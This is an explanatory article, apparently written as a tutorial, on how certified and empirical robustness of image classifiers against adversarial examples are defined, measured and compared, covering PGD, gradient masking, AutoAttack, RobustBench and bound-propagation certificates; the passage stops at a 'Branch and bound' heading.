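# Certified and empirical robustness: what each guarantee covers and how the two are compared

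## Robust accuracy and the two ways of bounding it

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as images, into a fixed list of classes. Its adversarial robustness is its ability to keep giving the right answer when somebody makes a small, deliberate change to the input. Researchers measure this by robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the classifier gets right under every change within a stated limit. Finding the exact value usually takes too much computation, so researchers bound it from two sides. They attack the classifier and count the inputs on which every attack fails, which gives its empirical robustness, an upper bound. They also prove, one input at a time, that no change within the limit can make the answer wrong, which gives its certified robustness, a lower bound. The two figures for a single classifier can be far apart.

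Researchers first studied such changes as a security problem. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) searched for altered inputs that classifiers of handwritten digits and malicious PDF files would most confidently get wrong, while staying within a maximum distance of the original. This limit represents how much an attacker can change the input. For example, a spammer can change only so many words before the message stops making sense.

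Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed the same weakness in image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial example". For every network they studied and every image they tried, they found a barely visible change that produced a wrong label. One of their digit classifiers misclassified only 1.54% of ordinary test images, but changes averaging 0.065 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise does far less damage. When the noise was about sixteen times larger, the digits were hardly readable, but about half of them were still classified correctly. Harmful changes are therefore rare, and an attacker has to search for them.

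### What counts as a small change

From here on, an adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, within a chosen limit, so that the model gets it wrong. The perturbation set P(x) contains all the changed versions of an input x that the attacker may use. It is usually a ball of radius ε around x, which contains every input whose distance from x is at most ε. Two distance measures are most common.

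The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, so a radius of 0.1 lets the attacker move every pixel by up to 0.1 at once. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the attacker can concentrate a limited total change on a few pixels or spread it over many. In a digit image of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, shifting every pixel by 0.1 is a change of size 0.1 in ℓ∞ but 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 in ℓ2. A radius therefore means little without its norm. The changed input must usually also remain a valid image. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017), for instance, considers only the part of the ball in which every pixel lies between 0 and 1.

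A neural network classifier computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. Its margin m is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. A positive margin means a correct prediction (a tie counts as a mistake here, though conventions vary). The network is robust at x if the margin stays positive everywhere in the perturbation set:

min m(x′) > 0, taken over all x′ in P(x).

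Robust accuracy at radius ε is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly under every perturbation of size at most ε. This includes the zero perturbation, so an input that the network misclassifies without any perturbation never counts. At ε = 0, robust accuracy equals clean accuracy, the share of unchanged test inputs that the network classifies correctly.

### A network small enough to solve exactly

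Take a network with a single input and two hidden neurons. Each neuron applies the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. The original input is x = 0, the attacker may move it anywhere in [−1, 1], and the margin is

m(x) = c − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = c − |x|,

where the constant c is the margin at the unchanged input. To find the minimum, split the interval in two. For x ≥ 0 the second neuron outputs zero and m(x) = c − x, which is lowest at x = 1. For x ≤ 0 the first neuron outputs zero and m(x) = c + x, which is lowest at x = −1. Either way the minimum is c − 1. With c = 1.5 it is 0.5, so the network is robust. With c = 0.8 it is −0.2, so the network is not robust, and any x beyond 0.8 in either direction is an adversarial example.

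The same method works in principle for any ReLU network and any ℓ∞ ball. Once every neuron is fixed as on or off, the network is a linear function under linear constraints, which standard solvers minimise quickly. But there can be too many cases to check, because a network with n ReLU neurons has up to 2ⁿ of them. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) worked with prototype networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each had 300 neurons, which gives up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, cases.

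Clever solvers skip most of these cases, but probably no solver can always do so. Katz and colleagues argued that the underlying problem is NP-complete, which puts it among a large family of problems for which nobody knows an algorithm that is fast on every instance. Their argument translates a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle gives a list of clauses, each naming three true-or-false variables or their negations, and asks whether some assignment makes at least one entry in every clause true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU evaluates a clause:

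y = 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃).

The result is 0 if all three entries are 0, and 1 otherwise. The sum of the results can reach the number of clauses only if the puzzle has a solution. (An extra piece of network forces the inputs to lie close to 0 or 1.) So a fast general method for deciding whether a network can reach a given output would also solve every 3-SAT puzzle. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired flaws in the original proof, and showed that the problem stays hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

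The question of whether a bad input exists is NP-complete. Robustness is the opposite claim, that every allowed input is fine, and Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, lists this kind of "for all" question as co-NP-complete for ReLU networks. Papers often miss this distinction and call robustness verification NP-complete. The distinction doesn't change the worst-case running time, but it affects what counts as evidence, as discussed below.

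Worst-case hardness also does not determine how hard a particular network is to verify. In one test by Katz and colleagues, proving robustness around a single input took 6 seconds at a radius of 0.01 and about four hours at 0.1. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, that slightly randomising a network's weights does not remove the worst-case difficulty, but it does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify. In practice, many of them are. According to *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026), solvers often cannot settle difficult cases within a reasonable computing budget, despite years of progress.

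### The ordering

Where the exact answer is out of reach, two bounds take its place. Empirical robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly after a stated set of attacks, each of which searches the perturbation set for a mistake. Certified accuracy is the share that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier, a program that looks for proofs, establishes robustness at the stated radius. The verifier is sound if it never declares a non-robust input robust. Given a sound verifier,

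certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy ≤ clean accuracy.

Each inequality follows from considering one input at a time. The first holds because any input that a sound verifier certifies as robust is robust. The second holds because the perturbation set of a robust input contains no mistake, so no attack confined to that set can find one. The third holds because an input counts as surviving the attacks only if the network classified it correctly beforehand. The ordering is exact for a given test set and involves no statistics.

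The ordering is guaranteed only if all three quantities refer to the same model, inputs and perturbation set. An attack figure from the first thousand test images and a certified figure from all ten thousand can come out in the wrong order even if both are correct. The perturbation sets don't have to match exactly, since a verifier may safely cover more than the attacker can use. If it ignores the rule that pixels lie between 0 and 1, its proofs still hold for every valid image, though it may prove fewer images robust. But if the attacker can use perturbations that the verifier didn't cover, the ordering may fail.

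A verifier's soundness can be probabilistic. *SoK*, a survey of certified methods (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), distinguishes deterministic verifiers from probabilistic ones, which reject a non-robust input only with a stated probability such as 99.9%. With a probabilistic verifier, the first inequality has a small chance of failing.

### Proven, broken, undecided

Every input that the network classifies correctly falls into one of three groups. It is proven if the verifier proves it robust, broken if someone has found an adversarial example for it, and undecided otherwise. The following invented figures are for a test set of 1,000 images.

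| Outcome | Images | Counts towards |
|---|---|---|
| Proven | 450 | certified, empirical and clean accuracy |
| Undecided | 200 | empirical and clean accuracy |
| Broken | 250 | clean accuracy only |
| Wrong before any change | 100 | none |

Clean accuracy is 90%, empirical robust accuracy is 65% and certified accuracy is 45%. The gap between empirical robust accuracy and certified accuracy is 20 percentage points, which equals the undecided share. Robust accuracy lies between 45% and 65%. The table gives no basis for narrowing that range or for using its midpoint as an estimate.

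Some verifiers also return adversarial examples, and the gap between empirical and certified robust accuracy equals the share of undecided inputs only if the inputs with those examples are counted as broken. Counting them can noticeably lower the empirical figure. For example, the verifier of Tjeng and colleagues found more adversarial examples than a strong gradient-based attack did.

An undecided input is either robust or not, and more computing time or a better tool may reveal which. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it settles every case with a proof or a counterexample. An incomplete verifier gives up some precision for speed, typically by computing a lower bound on the margin. If the bound is positive, the input is proven robust. Otherwise it stays undecided. Under a time limit, a complete verifier can also leave inputs undecided.

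The two bounds coincide when every test sample has either an adversarial example or a proof of robustness. Tjeng and colleagues achieved this at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 for a classifier of MNIST digits, a standard set of small handwritten-digit images. They found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the test samples and proved the rest robust, so robust accuracy was exactly 95.62%. They described this as the first exact figure of its kind for an MNIST classifier.

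### What a success or a failure establishes

One adversarial example proves that the network is not robust at the original input. Anyone can verify the example, however it was found, by measuring its distance from the original and running the network once. A failed attack does not prove robustness, because the attack may have missed an adversarial example. Biggio and colleagues already noted that their search, which moves step by step in the direction that lowers the classifier's score, can stop at a point that the classifier still gets right. A single failure is also weak evidence of robustness, as the small network shows. Suppose an attack tests one point drawn at random from [−1, 1]. With c = 1.5 it always fails, because no adversarial example exists. With c = 0.8 it fails four times out of five, although the network is not robust.

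A proof from a sound verifier establishes robustness against every attack within the perturbation set, including attacks not yet invented, but a failed proof leaves open whether the network is robust. For example, a verifier might show only that the margin of the c = 1.5 network stays above −0.5. The network is robust, but this bound, though true, does not prove it because it does not rule out a negative margin.

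A failure of robustness always has short evidence. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) shows this for ℓ∞ balls. The evidence lists which neurons are on and which are off at the bad input, and a linear solver can then check that such an input exists. (The argument does not carry over to ℓ2 balls, because linear constraints cannot describe their curved surface.) A proof of robustness, by contrast, has to rule out a mistake in all of the on-off cases together. Unless NP and co-NP turn out to be equal, which most complexity theorists doubt, some robust networks have no short proof of robustness.

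### Robust is not the same as certifiable

A low certified accuracy can thus mean that the network is fragile, or that it is robust but the verifier cannot prove it. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with built-in guarantees, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) argue that robustness and certifiability are logically independent, and give an example of each without the other. A network trained on heavily altered copies of its data may be very hard to fool, yet there may be no way to prove it. A linear classifier is trivial to certify, because the distance from an input to its decision boundary has an exact formula, but that distance can be tiny.

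A worked example shows how small these radii can be. A two-class linear classifier computes a weighted sum of 784 pixels, with every weight equal to 0.1 or −0.1, and predicts according to the sign of the sum. For one image, the sum is 0.5. Ignoring the limits on valid pixel values, the exact ℓ2 radius is 0.5 divided by the Euclidean length of the weights, 0.5 / 2.8, or about 0.18. The exact ℓ∞ radius is 0.5 divided by the sum of the absolute weights, 0.5 / 78.4, or about 0.006, which is less than two steps on the usual 256-level grey scale. If every test image had these radii, certified accuracy and robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 would both be zero.

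The heavily trained network might also have a certified accuracy of zero at that radius. Its accuracy under attack stays high, though, while the linear classifier's falls to zero. High accuracy under attack is reliable evidence of robustness only if the attacks are strong.

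## What accuracy under attack shows

Empirical robust accuracy is only as reliable as the attack used to measure it. An image's perturbation set contains too many inputs to try one by one, so most attacks use the network's gradient to guide the search. The attacker chooses a loss, a number that rises as the network's answer gets worse, and computes the direction in which a small change to the input raises it fastest. This requires white-box access, meaning that the attacker knows the network's structure and weights. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs.

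### Projected gradient descent

The usual gradient attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran it in ℓ∞ balls as follows:

1. Start at a random point in the ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss there, and move every pixel by a fixed step α, up or down, whichever raises the loss.
3. Project the result back into the ball. Any pixel that is now more than ε from its original value returns to the nearest value within ε.
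4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times. If the network still answers correctly, restart from another random point.

In symbols, one round is x ← Proj(x + α · sign(∇L(x))). In an ℓ2 ball, the step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks the total change to length ε if it has grown longer. (Despite its name, the attack climbs the loss. It descends on the negative of the loss, which comes to the same thing.)

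For the two-neuron network from the previous section with c = 0.8, the margin is m(x) = 0.8 − |x|, so every x with |x| > 0.8 is an adversarial example. If the loss is −m(x), its slope is 1 for positive x and −1 for negative x. The slope is undefined at 0, and this example assumes that the software returns zero for the slope of a ReLU there. An attack that starts at 0 therefore computes a gradient of zero and does not move. After a thousand steps it is still at 0, where the margin is 0.8, and it reports that the network is robust.

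An attack that starts at 0.1 and takes steps of 0.25 moves to 0.35, 0.6 and then 0.85, where the margin is −0.05 and the network is already wrong. The fourth step leads to 1.1, and the projection brings it back to 1, where the margin has its minimum of −0.2. With only two steps, the attack would have stopped at 0.6 and missed the failure. Four steps are enough from every start except 0, and a random start practically never lands on 0.

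Real networks have many separate peaks in the loss, and PGD climbs whichever one is near its starting point. Mądry and colleagues examined how much this matters by running PGD from 100,000 random starts around individual images. They found that the peaks lay far apart but had nearly the same height, with no outliers, and conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much higher peaks than PGD does. They acknowledged that isolated higher peaks might exist.

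### Defences that hide the gradient

PGD fails badly when the gradient carries no information. Suppose someone tries to defend the c = 0.8 network by rounding every input to the nearest multiple of 0.5. Inputs beyond 0.75 then round to 1 and produce a mistake, so the network becomes slightly less robust. But rounding is flat between its jumps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD never moves from its random start. It finds the failure only if that start already lies beyond 0.75, so with one start it misses the failure three times out of four.

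Researchers call this gradient masking. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used "obfuscated gradients" for cases where the defence's design makes masking inevitable. They described three causes and a way around each.

Operations such as rounding shatter the gradient, leaving it absent or wrong. Attackers can get around this with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which runs the real defence forwards but replaces the operation with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. For rounding, the approximation can be to leave the input unchanged. In the rounded network, an attack starting at 0.3 then moves to 0.55 and 0.8, which rounds to 1 and gives a margin of −0.2. Attacks that start within 0.25 of zero remain stuck because their inputs still round to 0, so the attacker needs restarts even with BPDA.

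Randomised defences alter the input or the network differently at each run, so a single gradient may point in almost any direction. Attackers counter this with Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many draws of the randomness. Defences that clean up an input through a long loop of computations make the gradient vanish or explode. Against these, the attacker searches only among inputs that the loop would leave unchanged, so the attacker can compute the gradient without the loop.

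To see how common the problem was, Athalye and colleagues examined the nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks circumvented six of these completely and one partially, within the limits each paper had set for the attacker. Accuracy fell to 0% for four of the seven and to 5% and 9% for two others. Several of the papers had combined their defence idea with adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples found by an attack at each step, but these figures are for the idea alone. The other two defences were both forms of adversarial training. The one by Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.031.

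Athalye and colleagues also listed symptoms that should make a researcher suspicious. A one-step attack may beat an attack with many steps, or a black-box attack may beat a white-box one, although the white-box attacker has strictly more information. Random sampling may find adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses, as in the rounded network. A larger radius may not make the attack more successful, and the attack may still fail on some inputs even when the radius is unlimited.

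### Thirteen more defences

After 2018, researchers increasingly tested their defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence being tested. By early 2020 nearly every new defence came with such a test. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined whether these tests were good enough. They circumvented all thirteen defences they chose from three leading conferences, mostly reducing accuracy to that of an undefended or baseline model. They sent their results to each defence's developers, all of whom acknowledged that the attacks worked, except for one group that did not reply to the first message.

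The count is not a failure rate for defences in general, because Tramèr and colleagues chose papers to illustrate different ideas, not at random. They did fix the selection beforehand and report every case. The reasons for the failures are more informative. Breaking the thirteen defences required no new technique. The original authors had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without working out how to break their own. Some had chosen a loss that does not track the attack's success, so even maximising it perfectly could produce an input the network classifies correctly. The complexity of the original attacks was another problem, and the successful attacks were consistently simpler.

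Some of the defences, when combined with adversarial training, produced models that were less robust than adversarial training alone. The training had used an attack that the defence itself weakened.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences they studied, and that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. If they are right, someone skilled has to design an attack for each defence, and a reader can't tell whether high accuracy under attack reflects a good defence or a weak attack.

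### AutoAttack

A month later, Croce and Hein (2020) nevertheless proposed an automated test, AutoAttack, in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. AutoAttack runs four attacks with the same settings for every model and counts an input as broken if any of them succeeds.

| Part | How it searches | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy loss | PGD with a self-adjusting step, 100 steps | Removes the choice of step size |
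| APGD with targeted DLR loss | The same search towards each of nine wrong classes | Ignores the scale of the network's scores |
| Targeted FAB | Seeks the smallest change that reaches each of nine wrong classes | Pursues a different goal and copes with some masking |
| Square Attack | Random search with 5,000 queries | Needs no gradient |

Auto-PGD (APGD) begins with a step of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole ball. At set checkpoints, it halves the step if fewer than 75% of the recent moves raised the loss, or if the best loss so far has stopped improving, and then resumes from the best point found. Croce and Hein observed that the loss under ordinary PGD levelled off after a few iterations for most step sizes. Running PGD for a thousand steps may therefore test a model little more than running it for fifty.

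The DLR loss, or difference of logits ratio, deals with an accidental form of masking. The usual cross-entropy loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. Suppose that the three highest class scores are 10, 7 and 4, with the correct class first. The runner-up then has a probability of about 0.05, and the gradient is usable. Multiply all scores by 100 and the network makes exactly the same predictions, but the runner-up's probability falls to about 10⁻¹³⁰. Ordinary single-precision arithmetic rounds that to zero, and the gradient with it. The DLR loss divides the gap between the correct class and its best rival by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores:

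DLR = −(10 − 7) / (10 − 4) = −0.5,

which is the same before and after the multiplication. On one CIFAR-10 classifier with this problem, the cross-entropy attack left an accuracy of 79.67%, barely below the clean accuracy of 81.30%. The targeted DLR attack reduced it to 41.16%.

Each of the four attacks does badly on some models. Across the models that Croce and Hein tested, the cross-entropy attack was up to 89 percentage points worse than the best of the four, Square Attack up to 70 and FAB up to 59. The targeted DLR attack was always within 12 points of the best. The attacks also break different inputs. On another classifier, the best single attack left 31.19% of inputs correctly classified, while all four together left 29.35%.

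Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 deterministic models from recent papers. For 48 of them, it gave a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. For the remaining model, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of an attack with 180 restarts, which needs far more computation. They also tested nine randomised models, averaging gradients over 20 draws, and found that every published accuracy was too high. Seven were too high by more than 10 points, including one that fell from 47.6% to 9.9%.

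Before AutoAttack, readers could not tell whether a difference between two papers' figures came from the defences or the attacks. Its attacks are fixed and have nothing to tune, which removes much of that ambiguity and lets anyone with the model repeat the test. But Croce and Hein recommended it as the minimal test for a new defence, not as the ultimate attack.

### RobustBench's rules

The public leaderboard RobustBench settles the disagreement over automation by restricting which models it accepts. According to its website, a standard test can estimate robustness accurately without adaptive attacks, but only if the models meet certain restrictions. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) lists three. A model must in general have non-zero gradients with respect to its input, which excludes defences that quantise the input, for example by rounding. It must give the same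 output every time for the same input, which excludes randomised defences. It must also not run an optimisation loop while classifying, because computing gradients through such a loop is difficult or requires a great deal of computation.

These are close to the three causes of obfuscated gradients. A defence that breaks a rule may still have value. Croce and colleagues argued only that such defences often hinder gradient attacks without adding much robustness, and that no standard test works across them. The project's page on PyPI, the public index of Python software, exempts methods with provable guarantees from this judgement, such as classifiers that vote over noisy copies of the input, but the leaderboard's rules still exclude them.

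Entrants must also have a public paper and share the trained model so that the maintainers can run AutoAttack themselves. If another attack reduces accuracy further, the leaderboard shows the lower figure in a separate column.

An evaluation that follows the rules can still give an unreliable figure. One model had a published accuracy of 52.4%, which AutoAttack reduced to 18.50%. Unusually, Square Attack accounted for more than 10 points of that drop, after the white-box attacks had finished. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of a single run, accuracy fell to 7.40%. AutoAttack's figure had been 11 points too high because it made too few queries. Croce and colleagues then added a warning that appears whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks. At the time, it flagged only that model on the leaderboard.

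### How far to trust the standard test now

AutoAttack remains the accepted test. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) uses its results for 186 RobustBench models, the newest from 2024, and describes it as widely accepted and strong. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reviews the broken defences from 2017 to 2020 and concludes that adversarial training still holds up empirically. Neither paper runs new attacks on the old models. They show that researchers still trust the test, which is weaker evidence than a new attempt to beat it.

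Better evidence comes from models tested with more than AutoAttack. For the three leading CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench's ℓ∞ leaderboard in 2021, all adversarially trained, the developers had added a further attack. It lowered accuracy under attack by 0.02, 0.01 and 0.06 percentage points. These small drops are reassuring, although the added attack also followed gradients and might miss the same adversarial examples as AutoAttack.

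A proof of robustness can limit how many failures an attack could have missed. Croce and Hein tested an MNIST classifier trained for provable robustness, with a verified accuracy of 93.32% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, so the attack missed failures on at most 0.64% of the test images. Most models have no such tight proof, and how many failures an attack could have missed on them is unknown.

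For adversarially trained image classifiers that meet RobustBench's rules, the accuracy measured under AutoAttack has stayed close to the lowest found by any known attack. But if a defence uses rounding, randomness, loops or other unusual parts, a high score on the standard test is little evidence of robustness until someone has tried an attack designed for that defence.

### What the figure licenses

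One of the stronger CIFAR-10 classifiers in Croce and Hein's study classified 8,969 of the 10,000 test images correctly, a clean accuracy of 89.69%. AutoAttack, at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, caused it to misclassify 3,016 of these, which reduced its accuracy to 59.53%. For each of the other 5,953 images, AutoAttack ran about 1,900 steps of gradient-based search and 5,000 black-box queries without causing an error.

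The result shows that robust accuracy on these images, at this radius, is at most 59.53%, and that these four attacks, at these settings, fail on the surviving images. It does not show that 59.53% of the images are robust, or that attacks with other methods or a larger budget would fail. A paper that reports only "accuracy under PGD" leaves out the loss, the step size, the number of steps and the number of restarts, so readers can't tell which attack the model withstood.

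Later attacks can only lower a model's measured accuracy under attack. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues has withstood years of attacks better than almost any other defence, yet AutoAttack lowered its accuracy from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%.

Accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so ranking models by it can put them in the wrong order. For example, if model A has 55% accuracy under AutoAttack and model B has 50%, A's robust accuracy could still be 40% and B's 49%, because the test may have missed many more failures in A even though it applied equal effort to both.

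### CLEVER, an estimate that is neither attack nor proof

Some robustness scores are neither lower nor upper bounds on true robustness. The best-known is CLEVER, which Tsui-Wei Weng and colleagues introduced in 2018 to estimate the radius within which a prediction stays the same. It samples points in a ball around the input and computes how steeply the margin changes at each. It then uses extreme value theory, the statistics of record values, to estimate the steepest slope anywhere in the ball from the steepest slopes in the sample. The score is the margin at the input divided by that estimate. If the estimate were the true maximum, the score would be a proven radius, because the margin could not reach zero at any smaller distance.

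On the c = 0.8 network, the slope has size 1 at every sampled point, so the score is 0.8 / 1 = 0.8, which is exactly right. Weng, Zhang and colleagues compared CLEVER with exact results from Reluplex on small networks in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) and found it close to the true minimum distance. They also described it as an estimate without a certificate.

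In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018), Ian Goodfellow argued that CLEVER's estimate of a lower bound is not itself a lower bound, and that the masking that makes gradient attacks fail also makes the score too high. In the rounded network, for instance, every sampled slope is zero, so the estimated radius is limited only by the size of the sampled ball, while the true radius is 0.75.

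Weng and colleagues replied later that year in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, proposing to compute the slopes with BPDA so that the score can handle defences that transform the input in non-differentiable ways. For the rounded network this gives slopes of size 1 and a score of 0.8, which is far better than an unlimited radius but still exceeds 0.75. The change addresses this kind of masking but does not answer Goodfellow's other point, because the repaired score can still overstate the network's robustness. CLEVER also produces no adversarial example to check, so it cannot count towards the empirical figure either.

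Newer scores described as "certified" raise the same question. Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, calculate a radius for each input from the difference between the probabilities of the correct class and its nearest rival. The radius depends on a temperature, which scales the class scores before the network converts them into probabilities. They choose the temperature that makes the score's ranking of models agree best with the ranking by clean accuracy. On 17 CIFAR-10 models, the resulting order correlated at 0.871 with RobustBench's. Scaling all the class scores changes no prediction, so it cannot change the distance to the nearest adversarial example. But it can change the calculated radius, and with enough scaling every correctly classified input gets nearly the maximum of about 1.25, however fragile it is. The score may well be useful for ranking models, but it needs a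 further argument before it can count as a lower bound on that distance.

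## Certificates from bounds on the network's output

A positive lower bound on the margin certifies an input against every attack within the perturbation set, known or not. A rough bound is easier to compute than the true minimum and may still be positive, so the methods below differ mainly in how much precision they give up to save computation.

The two-neuron network from the first section is a convenient test. With c = 1.5 its margin is

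m(x) = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x),

and its true minimum over [−1, 1] is 0.5, so a good method should be able to prove the network robust.

### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) passes a lower and an upper limit for every neuron through the network, one layer at a time. It stores each interval as a centre μ and a half-width r. If a linear layer computes Wx + b, the new intervals have

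centre Wμ + b and half-width |W|r,

where |W| is the weight matrix with every minus sign removed. The half-width rule assumes that each input moves in whichever direction pushes the neuron furthest. A ReLU never falls when its input rises, so IBP simply applies it to both limits.

On the example network this takes four steps:

1. The input has centre 0 and half-width 1.
2. The first layer has weights 1 and −1 and no bias. Both neurons get centre 0 and half-width 1, which is the interval [−1, 1].
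3. The ReLU turns each interval into [0, 1], with centre 0.5 and half-width 0.5.
4. The last layer has weights −1 and −1 and bias 1.5. The margin gets centre −0.5 − 0.5 + 1.5 = 0.5 and half-width 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which is the interval [−0.5, 1.5].

The lower bound is −0.5, so IBP fails to certify a robust input. The margin would be −0.5 only if both neurons output 1 for the same input, but the first outputs 1 only at x = 1 and the second only at x = −1. IBP bounds each neuron's output without tracking which input produces it, so it adds up worst cases that cannot occur together. At a smaller radius ρ the lower bound is 1.5 − 2ρ, so IBP certifies the input only for radii below 0.75, half the true distance of 1.5.

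The rule is exact for any single neuron in the first layer. In *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang write it for an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, where the input to neuron j ranges over its original value plus or minus ε times the sum of its absolute weights. The bounds start to loosen in the second layer, and in a deep network each layer's slack widens the intervals that enter the next.

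IBP takes about twice the computation of an ordinary forward pass, since each layer handles a centre and a half-width. It can therefore run on almost any network that fits in memory, but its bounds are usually too loose to prove anything about a large network that wasn't trained using these bounds. IBP fits the ℓ∞ norm best, because an ℓ∞ ball is itself a box of intervals. Li and colleagues list interval methods as usable for ℓ1 and ℓ2 as well, but with looser bounds.

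### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation keeps the information that intervals lose by bounding each neuron with a linear function of the previous layer instead of a constant, so terms with opposite effects can cancel.

Only the ReLUs need approximating. Suppose that a neuron's input z lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, the ReLU passes z through unchanged, and if u is at most 0, it always outputs 0. Such a neuron is stable: it acts as a linear function over the whole perturbation set and introduces no error. A neuron with l below 0 and u above 0 is unstable. Its graph has a bend, and the smallest convex region that contains the graph is a triangle:

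y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The last condition is the straight line that joins the two ends of the graph. In the example network l = −1 and u = 1 for both neurons, so the line is y ≤ (z + 1)/2. The first neuron has z = x and the second has z = −x, which gives

ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2.

The two right-hand sides add up to 1 because x cancels, so the margin is at least 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 and the input is certified. This bound equals the true minimum because it is exact at both ends of the interval, where the margin is lowest, although it is far too low at x = 0, where the margin is 1.5.

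A general-purpose solver can minimise the margin subject to all the triangles at once, but that is slow for large networks. CROWN, the best-known of the faster methods, instead picks one line above and one line below each unstable ReLU and substitutes them backwards, from the output to the input. Where a neuron lowers the margin, CROWN uses its upper line, and where a neuron raises the margin, it uses the lower line. The result is a single linear function that lies below the margin everywhere in the perturbation set:

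m(x) ≥ a · x + d.

The minimum of a · x + d over an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x₀ is a · x₀ + d − ε‖a‖₁, where ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of a. For an ℓ2 ball, the Euclidean length of a replaces ‖a‖₁.

The lower line can be any y = αz with α between 0 and 1, since all of these stay below the ReLU, and the best α depends on the rest of the network. α-CROWN refines the method by adjusting all these slopes with gradient ascent to raise the final bound. Every choice of α gives a valid bound, so a poor search can only make the network look less robust than it is, whereas stopping a PGD attack, which is also a gradient search, too soon makes the network look more robust than it is.

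The method first needs bounds l and u for every neuron. The interval rule gives them for the first layer. In deeper layers, the tool can treat each neuron as the output and run the same backward substitution, which takes most of the computation. Li and colleagues note that the tightness of the final bound depends on these intermediate bounds. Like IBP, linear relaxation gives its tightest results for ℓ∞.

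### Where the triangles fail

The triangle bound is not always this good. Raghunathan and colleagues give an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two neurons, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Both inputs range over [−1, 1], and the margin is 2.5 minus the sum of the neurons' outputs. That sum has a maximum of 2, so the true minimum of the margin is 0.5.

Each neuron's input ranges over [−2, 2], so its upper line is (z + 2)/2. Adding the two lines gives

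(x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 + (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 = x₁ + 2,

which reaches 3. The bound on the margin is −0.5, and the proof fails. (IBP does worse, with −1.5.) At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 both neurons output 1, but each triangle allows 1.5. The triangles bound the neurons separately, so they admit pairs of outputs that the network cannot produce.

Raghunathan and colleagues proposed a relaxation that treats the neurons jointly. It uses the fact that y = ReLU(z) exactly when y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0. The last condition contains products, which linear solvers cannot handle. The relaxation therefore replaces each product of two quantities in the network with a new variable and requires the matrix of these variables to be positive semidefinite, as any matrix of actual products is. In the two-input network, this lowers the largest possible sum from 3 to 1 + √2, or about 2.41, so the margin is at least 0.09 and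 the input is certified.

The semidefinite bound's advantage over the linear bound grows with the size of the network. For a layer of m neurons with d inputs and random weights of 1 or −1, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the linear bound on the sum of the neurons grows like md, while the semidefinite bound grows only like m√d + d√m. On an adversarially trained digit classifier, the semidefinite bound certified most test images, while the linear bound certified none. But a network with 10,000 neurons has about 50 million pairs of neurons, so the semidefinite method soon needs too much time and memory.

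### Branch and bound

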